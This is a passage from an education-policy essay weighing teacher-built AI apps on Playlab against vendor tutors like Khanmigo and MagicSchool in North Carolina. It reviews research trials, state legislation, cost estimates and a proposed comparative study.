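Kristen DiCerbo of Khan Academy gives a strong practical reason to leave building AI tools to specialists. "You can't just test a prompt once and call it a day," she said in a separate interview with Education Week. While developing Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, her team set up systems to run each prompt repeatedly and check the results. The team also had to track versions because it was constantly changing the wording. When a prompt got too long, the model began to ignore parts of it at random.

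Few teachers could do this by hand. Suppose Ms. Rivera's app still writes the conclusion for one student in twenty. She would need to run the test 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this before her students do. At two minutes a test, that is about two hours for a single fault, and she should repeat the tests whenever she changes the instructions. Etxeandia says that a teacher can build a working tool on Playlab in under 60 minutes, so testing it properly could take longer than building it. If 1,000 teachers each did this for similar apps, they would spend about 2,000 hours, whereas a vendor can automate the test and run it once for all of them.

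A vendor can also employ people to handle security problems and adjust the product when a model changes. Khanmigo grew from about 68,000 users in Khan Academy's partner districts in the 2023–24 school year to more than 700,000 in 2024–25. Both repairs and mistakes reach all of those users at once.

Lawmakers have been the most influential supporters of ready-made tools in North Carolina. In June 2026, state senator Michael Lee defended a plan to give Khan Academy more than $10 million a year without competitive bidding, saying that state officials had spent years evaluating the platform (Jallow, 2026, *NC lawmakers defend AI earmark*).

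The legislature eventually approved less money and added a competitor. The North Carolina General Assembly's *2026 Appropriations Act* (2026) lets districts and charter schools use state money to contract with MagicSchool for grades 6 to 12, and a parallel program covers Khanmigo. Each program gets $2.5 million a year, according to NCDPI's *Summary SL2026-41 (SB 257)* (2026). The contracts last one year. Before signing another, a district must report how many students and teachers used the product and any effect it found on student outcomes. State-funded researchers must also report by April 2028 on how well both products work. None of these reports will cover apps that teachers build, so the state will probably learn less about those apps than about MagicSchool and Khanmigo.

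Some district leaders have made the same choice. MagicSchool held a webinar in October 2026 on how Onslow County Schools, on the North Carolina coast, went "from AI caution to a secure, district-wide launch". This is MagicSchool's description of its own customer, but it is easy to see why a superintendent would want one product to review and explain to parents, and one company to call when something breaks.

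State policy will make ready-made tools even more convenient. The North Carolina General Assembly told NCDPI to create a framework for judging AI tools, publish a list of those it has reviewed, and encourage schools to adopt them. NCDPI can review MagicSchool as one product. It could also review Playlab's platform, but it could hardly review every app on it, because teachers can edit their apps at any time. The framework has to cover privacy and security, fit with the state curriculum, and accessibility. The required criteria don't include whether students learn more, so being on the list won't show that a tool improves learning.

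The case for buying depends on schools' needs being similar enough for one product to serve them all, and on people using it once they have it. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, said in April 2026 that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for a lot of students, who didn't use it much. He later explained in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he meant the first version. He also said that decades of independent data support Khan Academy's main platform, and he contrasted it with "flashy, unproven AI tools" that he considers little more than wrappers.

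A wrapper is a thin layer of software around someone else's model, and the word would fit most Playlab apps. Ms. Rivera might reply that her rubric and her rule about averages are in the wrapper, and that those were what her students needed. Khan's decades of data can only be about the exercises and videos that Khan Academy had before Khanmigo, so they don't show that its chatbot teaches anything.

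### Teach how AI itself is made

A person can write excellent instructions for an app without knowing where the model's answers come from. Bank Street's Playlab workshop opened with an exercise in which people taught their group a dance using only words, to make the point that "if you can give instructions, you can build with AI". The exercise is a good way to learn how much a clear instruction has to include. But it doesn't cover how the dancers learned to move, which corresponds to how the model was trained.

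In *CreateAI*, Kafai, Lizárraga and Shapiro (2025) argue in detail for teaching that missing part. Their report came out of meetings of researchers, teachers and designers that the National Science Foundation funded in 2024 and 2025. They distinguish creating AI, in which students train a model on data they have chosen, from creating with AI, in which students make something with an existing model. Playlab apps fall under creating with AI. One participant wanted AI literacy to mean that "kids build the AI and decide how to train those models", and also decide whether and when to use AI.

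A class might train a small model to tell plastic bottles from cans, using photos the students take and label themselves. If they took all the bottle photos beside a sunny window, the model may classify a can beside the window as a bottle, because bright light was the easiest difference to pick up. The students can find the cause by looking through their photos, then add photos of bottles in the shade and retrain the model. Ms. Rivera can't find or fix her app's errors this way, because another company chose the training data and she never sees it.

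Kafai and colleagues describe a case where this mattered. A Black student of game design wanted an AI image generator to bring his hand-drawn characters to life. It kept lightening their skin and straightening their hair, even though he had asked for a Black man, and he had to repeat the words several times to get part of what he wanted. The cause was probably in the training images, in which case he could work around it with better prompts but not remove it. He was an undergraduate who knew clearly what he wanted, whereas a ten-year-old might accept the result.

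Students can also train small language models. Three teenagers made a "babyGPT" that wrote screenplays. Auditing a finished system is even easier because it requires no model training or code. Students give the system many slightly different inputs and compare the replies. Ms. Rivera's class could submit one lab report under ten different names and see whether the feedback changed. They could run this test on Playlab, so using it doesn't mean giving up this kind of inquiry.

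Kafai and colleagues don't oppose tools like Playlab. They give creating with AI equal weight and describe the two activities as a cycle. They value it when a student looks at what the AI produced, decides it's wrong and tries again. They also compare classroom tools to Play-Doh, which takes any shape but breaks easily, and LEGO, which is sturdier but limits what people can make. Plain-English instructions seem to me closer to Play-Doh.

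They assume that what students learn from a small model helps them judge a large one. Some of it should, since a student who has seen bad photos spoil a classifier has good reason to ask what data a chatbot learned from. But students can't find and fix the faults in ChatGPT's data, which is the most satisfying step when working with a small model.

The other difficulty is practical. Teachers need training and materials, and Kafai and colleagues also point to limits in the software. Most tools that let students train a model only support sorting things into categories, few offer good ways to test the result, and students who outgrow them often have no clear next step. A class can make a chatbot in one lesson, but collecting data, training a model and testing it properly would take several.

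North Carolina will soon have a place in the curriculum for this work. The State Board of Education must add AI to its computer science standards, and schools must use them by 2028–29. The law calls for AI literacy, including the responsible use of AI tools, so the board could write standards that don't require students to train a model.

The state budget does not show a clear position on this question. It ended an $800,000 grant program for coding and mobile app development that had supported 17 districts and one charter school in 2024–25. But it provided $2 million for after-school robotics and $4.5 million a year for SparkNC, a nonprofit that works with schools on high-tech learning programs.

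### Hold back

People who want schools to wait can point to the limited research. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb write in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that schools are adopting AI faster than researchers can evaluate it. They say few studies can show that AI caused a change, especially in American schools. Gaines (2026), in *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools*, calls research on how AI can help students "extremely limited". A lack of evidence doesn't show that AI is harmful. But the school day is full, so any new activity displaces an old one, and it seems fair to ask supporters of the new activity for proof.

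Sophia Chitlik, a state senator from Durham, applied this argument to Lee's plan. Jallow reports that she was struggling to find evidence that the plan was "a better investment than, say, $10 million in instructional assistance". If an assistant costs $40,000 a year in pay and benefits, $10 million would employ 250 of them for a year, or about two for each of the state's 115 school districts. Playlab should have to pass the same test. Even if a donor pays for the training, a teacher who spends ten hours on an app has ten fewer hours for students.

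Justin Parmenter, who writes about North Carolina's schools, objected in *NC legislators want to put an unproven AI bot* that the bill named a single vendor without competitive bidding, an independent review of the evidence or consultation with teachers. The final law names two vendors and orders a study, which addresses some of his objections. A teacher could agree with Parmenter completely and still decide to build her own tools, since most of his complaints are about vendors and the lawmakers who choose them.

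A deeper objection is that AI can take away the practice that students need. Sarah Levine of Stanford University grants that chatbots give reasonably good feedback when no person is available. But she told K-12 Dive that students sometimes "hand over the thinking work" of writing, and that the bots can produce B-plus work every time. A 2025 report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described how this could get worse over time. As Quartz summarizes it, students who leave their thinking to AI become less able to think for themselves.

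Many teachers share this concern. In a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll reported by ABC11, 54% of teachers said that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking, but 78% agreed that schools should teach the responsible use of AI. So at least 32% hold both opinions. Their worry about AI is presumably one reason they want schools to teach its responsible use.

Screen time is a separate problem that applies to excellent apps as much as poor ones, and also to training a model. North Carolina's draft guidelines on screen time suggest that the state takes the problem seriously.

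For this school year, two of the country's largest districts have banned some student use of generative AI. New York City bans it for students through eighth grade, and Los Angeles bans all student use of it on district devices. Kraai, director of innovation at a Massachusetts school for boys in grades four to nine, discusses both bans in *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools* and is torn. He writes that seventh graders who go without chatbots this year will very probably have other chances to use them, but that some experiences shouldn't wait, such as struggling with a question before seeing the answer. He also sees a downside to waiting too long, because students need to develop judgment about AI while teachers and parents are still around to help.

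The case for waiting is weaker if students use AI anyway. In a 2025 survey that Barnard and colleagues cite, 54% of middle and high school students said they had used it for school. A ban on district devices doesn't stop students from using AI on their phones at home. If Ms. Rivera's students can't use her app, which won't write their conclusions for them, some of them will use a chatbot that will. To make sure students still practice thinking, a school would probably have to do more than ban AI, such as have them write their reports on paper in class.

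### What schools can combine, and where they must choose

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who will use the AI. The fear that children will stop thinking doesn't apply to an app that helps a teacher plan labs. Playlab lists New York City's education department as a user, and the city's ban covers student-facing AI. Ms. Rivera could presumably build a planning tool in New York this year, but she couldn't give Lab Report Questions to her eighth graders.

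Age matters too. Meredith Ward Hill, NCDPI's consultant on emerging technologies, told ABC11 that the state wants AI awareness to begin in elementary school, with AI literacy in middle school and "AI fluency" in high school. She also wants teachers to use AI in ways that make students think more. A district could combine all four views in that sequence. Its youngest children would do nearly everything without AI, middle schoolers would audit a chatbot and train a small model, and high schoolers would build apps. Teachers would use a vendor's product for routine work and build their own tools where that product didn't meet their needs. Kafai and colleagues would add that a student who chooses not to use AI in a project shouldn't get a lower grade for it.

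But the district would soon run short of time. North Carolina's public school teachers must complete ten hours of self-paced AI training by June 30, 2028. Playlab's workshop with the Relay Graduate School of Education, which taught about 300 people to build tools, lasted five weeks. Many teachers who have just finished the required ten hours won't want another course. The district would also be short of money, because it can't spend its state allocation for Khanmigo or MagicSchool on Playlab.

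A district would need to know three things to choose well. One is whether the tools teachers build improve teaching and learning. If a teacher's knowledge of her students makes an app clearly better, Morris is right and the extra hours are worth it. If careful testing matters more, Lee's approach looks wiser. If neither kind of tool helps much, Chitlik's assistants would be the better purchase.

The district would also need to know what people learn about AI by building an app. Papert's theory suggests they should learn something, because they are making something other people will use. But they might learn only how to write instructions, in which case the students with the bottles and cans would have the better lesson.

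Last, it would need to know whether the apps are safe for students. Unlike with the other two questions, good results can't make up for a bad answer. If Ms. Rivera's app improved every eighth-grade lab report but exposed one student's private messages, her district would have to shut it down.

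## Do teacher-built tools help teaching and learning?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that used the same test to compare results from schoolteachers who built their own apps with results from those who used ready-made ones. The closest evidence comes from a study of California schools that tried both kinds of tool without comparison groups, a large experiment with university instructors who designed their own AI, and several trials of tutors that teachers had little part in designing.

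### Eighteen schools in California

The California program had a lot in common with Playlab's cohorts. The Silicon Schools Fund, a philanthropy that supports new kinds of schools, ran it in the 2024–25 school year for more than 80 educators, about half of them teachers and half administrators. They came from 15 charter schools, two private schools and one district school. Over six sessions they learned about AI tools, chose a problem at their school and designed a pilot to tackle it. They ran more than 30 pilots.

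Researchers from the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE) at Arizona State University observed the meetings, read the pilots' documents and interviewed 12 of the teams. According to *What California Teachers Are Trying, Building, and Learning with AI* (Waite, Weiner and Chu, 2025), a third of the participants had rarely used generative AI before, and by the end 97% used it at least weekly. Just over half of the educators the researchers interviewed had built their own bots or adapted existing tools.

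Wayne Pang, who teaches sixth-grade English at Allegiance STEAM Academy in Chino, built a chatbot called Hello Helper on Playlab because he wanted his students to be less afraid of writing. It encouraged them to use figurative language and descriptive detail in their stories, but it wrote only part of each response and left the rest to the students. After a handful of lessons, Pang set a writing task without the chatbot. He found that all his students used more figurative language and that many of the weaker writers wrote more. One student who had struggled to put two sentences together was now writing 300-word responses.

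Pang was right to take the chatbot away before he judged the writing, because otherwise he couldn't have told whether the metaphors were the students' or the chatbot's. But his students had also just spent several lessons on figurative language with a teacher who cared about it, and they might have improved as much with a worksheet. He also knew which pieces they wrote after using the chatbot, which may have affected his judgment. His result would have been much more convincing if he had included a second class with the same lessons but no chatbot, and a colleague had marked both sets of stories without knowing which was which.

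Navigator Schools, a charter network in central California, reported that detentions and referrals fell by 43% after its team built two tools. One writes a reflection assignment after a minor behavior incident, and the other helps run group discussions on social and emotional topics. In *Want Teachers to Learn How to Use AI for Instruction?* (Sparks, 2025), Ally Funk, a teacher on the team, said the assignment tool took weeks of trial and error. Staff could upload the school's behavior policies but not personal data about students, which limited the tool's ability to spot patterns. Navigator liked the tool enough to start expanding it to its other campuses.

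The 43% drop in referrals may overstate any improvement in students' behavior. A referral means a teacher has passed an incident to an administrator, and the tool helps teachers deal with incidents themselves, so referrals could fall a long way even if students behaved exactly as before. That would still free up a good part of the vice principal's week, since teachers used to refer most incidents to him and he estimated that they took up 60% of his time. To measure the change in behavior, Navigator would have to count every incident, including those that teachers settled in class.

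Clovis Global Academy's team had less success. They spent a lot of time designing an AI tool to sort students into small groups for lessons, but graded its output a "C-" and called it a failure. One administrator doubted that learning to work with the AI was worth the staff's time. A better model might be able to do the job now, but a spreadsheet might also be enough. The low grade suggests that participants felt free to report bad results, which makes the positive reports slightly easier to believe.

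Some of the positive results came from ready-made tools. At Rancho Milpitas Middle School, teachers who planned extra lessons with MagicSchool said it saved them 30% to 40% of their planning time. David Carcamo, a math teacher at Alpha Public Schools, reported larger gains in a class that used an AI tutor than in one that didn't. This was about the closest the program came to a controlled comparison, and the two classes may have differed in other ways. Carcamo expected to stop using the tutor because his school's curriculum schedule left little time for it.

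Waite and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of teachers building their own tools. The pilots had no control groups, most of the results are participants' own accounts, and the findings don't separate custom tools from ready-made ones. The Silicon Schools Fund also paid for the research, ran the program it studied, and gave the schools small grants to take part. The study is more useful for judging whether teachers can build tools. Many could after six sessions, but it took significant time, and often only people who already understood AI or had a technical partner succeeded. A North Carolina district should probably budget for a technical partner.

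### University instructors who designed their own AI

The best test so far of whether instructor-designed AI helps comes from universities. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) worked with the instructors of 55 classes in subjects such as statistics, data analytics and forecasting. The classes enrolled about 7,200 students over three semesters.

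Each instructor first wrote a proposal for using AI in the course. A homework helper built around the assignment and course materials qualified, but letting students use ChatGPT for homework didn't. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. Among the classes that went ahead, the most common designs were guides to the course and its materials (25 classes), coaches that question students without giving away the answer (19) and tutors for practice and exam preparation (18). In some classes students had to question a simulated client or defend a recommendation to a demanding executive.

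To estimate the effect, the researchers compared each class's exam scores with those from earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor. Suppose one course's average rises from 70 points to 76 with the new AI, while the average in a course that doesn't have its AI yet rises from 70 to 72. The estimated effect is four points, because something other than the instructor's AI seems to have added two points to both averages.

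Researchers usually express such differences in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. If about two-thirds of students score within 12 points of the average, the standard deviation is roughly 12 points, so a four-point gain is about a third of a standard deviation.

Li and colleagues found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when they analyzed individual students and 0.26 when they analyzed whole classes. A gain of 0.32 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. For comparison, they cite a median gain of 0.10 in randomized trials of school programs. The 0.32 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a barely noticeable 0.06 to a very large 0.59. They found no clear change in students' engagement or in course ratings.

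The researchers counted only exams that students took in person under supervision, so AI couldn't help with the answers. This is a strength, but it meant dropping ten class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term) under a rule the researchers hadn't announced in advance. Counting those dropped because of changes of instructor or curriculum and a few other problems, the learning analysis excludes 23 of the 67 class-terms. The main estimate also leaves out an instructor who never got the AI accurate enough to release and another who didn't properly tell students about it. Including those two gives similar results.

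Some of the gain may be specific to the exams. Students often praised the practice questions, and one liked getting questions "close to the ones I could expect on the exam". Practice is a good way to learn, but practicing on questions like one instructor's will probably raise scores on that instructor's exam more than on others.

The bigger limitation for North Carolina is that the waiting classes had no specially designed AI, so the trial compares an instructor's own AI with ordinary teaching, not with a good ready-made tool. Li and colleagues think their instructors succeeded where other projects failed because they knew their classes. That is plausible, but people who design a tool are also more likely to explain it, build lessons around it and fix it. A keen instructor might do all that with a bought product.

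The instructors also had a lot of help, including video meetings every two months, two in-person workshops, libraries of sample instructions, and a platform that the researchers developed with Google. Even so, 9 of the 25 instructors the researchers interviewed described technical trouble or repeated adjustments. One changed the AI's instructions several times, but it still gave away the answers to discussion questions. Ms. Rivera had a similar problem with her app, which kept offering to write conclusions.

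A smaller experiment at Harvard points the same way. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller drew on their own teaching to write lesson-by-lesson instructions for an AI physics tutor, then tested it with 194 students (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Kestin also gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, KQED reports. Students learned roughly twice as much from the tutor as from a well-designed class. However, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click Away* that the comparison covered only two lessons, with a test straight afterward.

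An app doesn't need to be complicated to teach well. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers made AI tutors from just two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for tutoring. Students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, gained as much from these tutors as from human ones. This is encouraging for anyone building on Playlab, where apps rely mostly on written instructions. But it offers less support for the argument from local knowledge, because the tutors did well without a teacher who knew the students.

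How much the instructions matter seems to vary. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a study of 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured approach to prompting gained 0.86 standard deviations over those who had only the slides, while unguided use made almost no difference. In another experiment in the same review, neither guided nor unrestricted AI had a clear effect on an exam without AI. The importance of a teacher's careful wording may range from crucial to nearly irrelevant depending on the app, so builders need to test their own apps with students.

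### Three trials of tutors that teachers didn't build

Of three large trials reported in 2026, one found a substantial gain, one a small gain and one a loss. The trials differ in many ways, but the most useful difference for a teacher to know about is how much the students used the tutor.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes Google's test of Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini chatbot that coaches students through problems, with 1,763 students at 12 schools in one district of Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 math classrooms either to ordinary lessons or to a group whose teachers used Gemini for half of each week's lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports that after eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI.

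Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that teachers had agreed to about 12 hours of use and the average student did 15. Google also describes the gain of 0.26 standard deviations as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The gain sounds larger in years because typical progress there is slow. The conversion implies only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its trial plan in advance. The analysis covered 1,423 students, about four-fifths of the total.

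In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, for two years in 18 middle schools. Within each school they randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling students would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial math sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions. Math scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

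Most students barely used Khanmigo as a tutor. Although 96% of students tried it, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student but that "most students don't use it that way".

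The gains were similar to what other research finds for Khan Academy practice without AI, so most of them may have come from the exercises rather than the AI. However, students in the comparison grades at 14 of the 18 schools also used practice software at least some of the time, which made it harder for the program to show an advantage.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Oreopoulos and Low also report this figure, but the calculation assumes that students get no benefit from the program once they leave the remedial sessions. If some of the benefit lasts, 0.14 is too high.

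The loss occurred at the University of Maryland, which tested a virtual study assistant before offering it to all its students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave the assistant to half of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in total. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this estimate is less certain. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions.

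But only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and around 40% of those users had a single session, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If that 15% accounted for the whole 0.37 standard deviation drop, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. That is an implausibly large effect for a study aid that many of its users opened only once.

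Much of the drop is more likely due to chance. Each group had only 15 instructors, and the outcome was the grades they gave, not scores on a common exam, so a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. Introducing an official assistant may also have made students feel freer to use other chatbots. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost said the university didn't have clear findings, and that the university has held off on a wider launch.

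Instructors also had some control over Maryland's assistant, choosing which course materials it could use and whether it answered directly or guided students toward the answer. Only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues found that 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. So giving instructors some control over an AI tool achieves little if they keep the default settings and students don't open it.

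Teachers had more say in Goblins, a math practice site with an AI tutor, where they picked the problems for each student and could upload their own. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who did less. She notes that the students who practiced more may simply have been more motivated. Half of all the students reached two problems a week, when usually only about 5% use educational software as much as its makers recommend. Two problems a week is not much, though, and only 6% of students spent half an hour a week on the site.

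These trials provide little evidence about whether Ms. Rivera's instructions are better than a company's, but more about whether her students will use what she makes. If Lab Report Questions is a link on the class website for anyone who wants help, most eighth graders will probably ignore it, as the Tennessee students mostly ignored Khanmigo. If every student has to bring a draft, get one comment and revise before handing in the report, they will at least use it, as the students in Sierra Leone did when Gemini was part of the lesson. One instructor in the 19-university trial found that students didn't use the AI without bonus points or a course requirement. A teacher may find an app she built easier to fit into a lesson, but she could require a ready-made tutor in the same way.

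She should also keep the rule against writing conclusions for students. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version only gave tutoring-style guidance did not do worse on the exam.

### What an app costs in teachers' time

Many teacher-built apps are meant to save teachers time on their own work, but saving time doesn't guarantee better lessons. In a randomized trial described by FutureEd, students whose teachers had an AI teaching assistant felt less motivated to learn. Students of teachers who were already weaker also scored lower on standardized final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested that teachers might be using AI "as a crutch". Building a tool might protect a teacher from this, because she has to decide what a good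 lesson looks like, but it doesn't protect colleagues who only use the tool.

A tool that saves teachers time also takes time to build and maintain. Suppose Ms. Rivera spends 20 hours making an app that turns her department's curriculum units into lesson outlines, then half an hour a week keeping it up to date. The app saves each teacher who uses it an hour a week. The number of weeks to break even is the building time divided by the net weekly saving. If she is the only user, the net saving is half an hour a week, so she would break even after 40 weeks, which is longer than a school year of about 36 weeks. If five teachers use the app, the net saving is four and a half hours a week, and the group would break even after about 4.4 weeks.

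All these numbers are invented, and some matter much more than others:

| Change to the example | One user | Five users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| Building takes 40 hours | 80 weeks | 8.9 weeks |
| Each user saves 45 minutes a week | 80 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
| Each user saves 30 minutes a week | Never | 10 weeks |
| Upkeep takes an hour a week | Never | 5 weeks |
| Each user saves 20 minutes more than with a ready-made tool | Never | 17 weeks |

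For a lone builder, the result depends mostly on the small gap between the weekly saving and the weekly upkeep. If she overestimates the saving by half an hour, the app never pays for itself. Checking the output also eats into the saving. Aniefuna, in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, describes seven math teachers who used ChatGPT to fit problems to their students' interests and had to spend extra time adapting what it gave them. (Minecraft is a game made of square blocks.)

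With five users, the app saves more time than it takes under every assumption in the table. Ms. Rivera does all the building and upkeep, so she still needs 40 weeks to recover the time she spends, while her four colleagues gain an hour each from the first week. A school that wants shared apps should give their builders time off from other duties. It should also find out whether colleagues will really use the app, because if they only try it once, the table's first column applies instead.

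The last row of the table is most relevant to North Carolina, where districts can use state money for MagicSchool in grades 6 to 12. If a teacher already has a product that saves 40 minutes a week, only the additional 20 minutes should count as a benefit of her own app.

Hours saved are the wrong measure for some apps. Pang spent weeks on his chatbot and still spent as much time teaching and preparing as before, so he would never get those weeks back. He still thought it worthwhile, because it took pressure off him when everyone had questions just before a deadline. Lab Report Questions doesn't save Ms. Rivera any time either. It comments on drafts that she never had time to read, so the right measure is how much her students learn for the hours she puts in.

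Those hours cost the district money even when Playlab is free for the school. She would spend 38 hours in the first year, 20 building the app and 18 maintaining it over 36 weeks. If an hour of her time costs the district $45 in pay and benefits, that comes to $1,710. The Tennessee program cost roughly $15 per student per year, or $1,800 for her 120 students, so her app would be slightly cheaper in the first year. After that, upkeep would cost about $810 a year, making the app much cheaper as long as she stays at the school and it keeps working.

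### A trial that would compare them

Teachers could help run a proper comparison. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes four-week trials of a ready-made tutor called Medly, in which secondary science teachers in England took part. An online platform randomly assigned each student to use Medly or not, and it also handled the statistics. Students in the comparison group couldn't open the relevant material.

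North Carolina could adapt this for eighth-grade science. Thirty teachers would receive the same training in building apps, and each would build one for the same unit. They would also receive an equal number of hours of training in using a ready-made tutor. A computwould randomly split each teacher's students into four groups. The first would use their own teacher's app, the second an app by another teacher in the trial, the third the ready-made tutor, and the fourth no AI. All four groups would do the same work for the same amount of class time.

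Comparing students who use their own teacher's app with students who use another teacher's app tests the argument from local knowledge. If the two groups do equally well, knowing one's own class adds little, and a district could share a few good apps instead of training everyone to build. If both groups do better than students using the ready-made tutor, teachers in general are writing better instructions than the company. If all three AI groups do about equally well, the district should buy or share whatever costs least. If none of them does better than the group without AI, the district should spend the money on something else.

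The test should be on paper, with no AI. Students might get the results of an experiment they haven't seen, including a wrong average, and write a conclusion. Someone who doesn't know which group each student was in would mark the test. Students would take a similar test a month later to see what they retained. The researchers should publish their plan beforehand and count every student in the group the computer assigned them to, including those who never opened the app. They should also record how many hours each teacher spent building, testing and fixing the app.

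The trial would need to be large enough to detect a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations, the typical effect of a school program. If a test at the start predicts half of the variation in final scores, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 784 students per group, or 3,136 across the four groups. Thirty teachers with 120 students each would provide 3,600, so about one in eight could drop out. If some teachers' apps turned out much better than others, the researchers would need more teachers to draw reliable conclusions about teachers in general.

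Splitting each class can't show whether building an app makes a teacher think harder about the unit and teach it better to everyone, because all four of her groups would share that benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign teachers, rather than students, to build an app or not, which would probably take well over a hundred teachers. The smaller trial is the sensible place to start because the state is already paying for research on MagicSchool and Khanmigo, due by April 2028, and adding students who use their own teacher's app would cost much less than a separate study.

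## Does building an app teach people how AI works?

Ms. Rivera's students could write better conclusions with her app without knowing how it works, and even after building it, she could understand it only slightly better than they do. But Playlab wants people to come away understanding AI, and a district might reasonably pay for the training for that reason alone.

A builder might learn to get better output, to judge when output is wrong, or to explain why the app behaves as it does. Writing instructions is good practice at getting better output, as Ms. Rivera found when she replaced "Give helpful feedback" with a more exact instruction.

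Testing an app gives some practice in judging output. Ms. Rivera knew how to average three numbers, so she noticed that her app had praised a conclusion based on a wrong average. A student who couldn't do the calculation would have accepted the app's friendly, confident reply. Students who build an app about a topic that is new to them will therefore miss many of the app's mistakes, however much they know about AI.

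Explaining the app's behavior is harder. The app may have missed the wrong average because the model was weak at arithmetic, didn't check the average, or was instructed to be encouraging. Ms. Rivera could investigate by removing "encouraging" and running the test ten times, then trying a different model with the same instructions. She would learn something about instructions, chance and the choice of model, but not why a model answers questions about the Civil War better than questions about her own town. That depends mostly on the text a company trained it on. To see how data shapes a model, people need to work with training data.

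Building an app could even strengthen some false beliefs about AI. *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) lists several that earlier researchers found among young people. Some think that an AI system improves by itself as people use it, or that it stores its training data and searches it for every answer. Others think that people program everything it does. A Playlab app can seem to confirm all three beliefs, because it can save information in its memory, it searches its references, and its builder writes its rules. A teacher could challenge the belief about searching in five minutes by deleting the references and showing that the app still answers, but she would have to know that students might hold it.

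People can also practice judging AI without building anything. In a workshop that Solyst and Peng (2025) describe in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, 17 teenagers looked for problems in an image generator, an image search and the suggestions in a search bar. They had guided discussions about ethics and a tool for recording what they found. Their hobbies, backgrounds and knowledge of current trends helped them spot problems. A school that mainly wants students to be harder to fool could start with a workshop like this.

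### What 87 educators built on Playlab

The most detailed record of what people do after training with Playlab comes from colleges. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 educators who took a self-paced online course designed to last nine weeks, at about four hours a week. By the middle of the course, the educators had learned about AI's abilities and limits, how to write instructions and how to evaluate replies. They then built 214 apps on Playlab, and the researchers analyzed the apps' instructions and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. A language model did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample.

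The builders of 27 apps left Playlab's template unedited. The other 187 apps all had instructions about what to do, but only about 71% addressed at least one limitation, usually by restricting the topic or asking for accuracy. A third had instructions to withhold direct answers, under 10% mentioned made-up information, and only three apps mentioned confidentiality.

Leaving something out doesn't prove that a builder didn't know about it. An educator may know that models make things up but doubt that telling them not to would help. About a third of the apps were for educators, who often want a direct answer.

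The template also makes the results harder to interpret. It had blanks or ready-written lines for things like the app's role, its users and the steps it should follow, and nearly 90% of the apps covered each of those. The course also taught two techniques that the template left out. Educators included worked examples in 31% of apps and told the model to reason step by step in 2%. Some of the success with the basics may therefore show only that people can fill in a template. The 2% matters little because many current models reason step by step without being told, but examples are still among the easiest ways to show a model what good feedback looks like.

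Few builders tested their apps thoroughly. Only 20 of the 87 repeatedly tested an app and revised it based on how it behaved, and they did this for 30 apps. Most tests covered routine use, so they missed 74% of the adversarial use (attempts to make an app misbehave) that intended users later tried. Ms. Rivera probably tested more thoroughly than most builders when she typed "just write it for me".

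Xiao and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test the educators' knowledge before and after, so they can't say how much anyone learned. Their record is still valuable because it shows what people did when nobody was grading them. It suggests that even about 18 hours of instruction doesn't reliably lead people to look for an app's faults.

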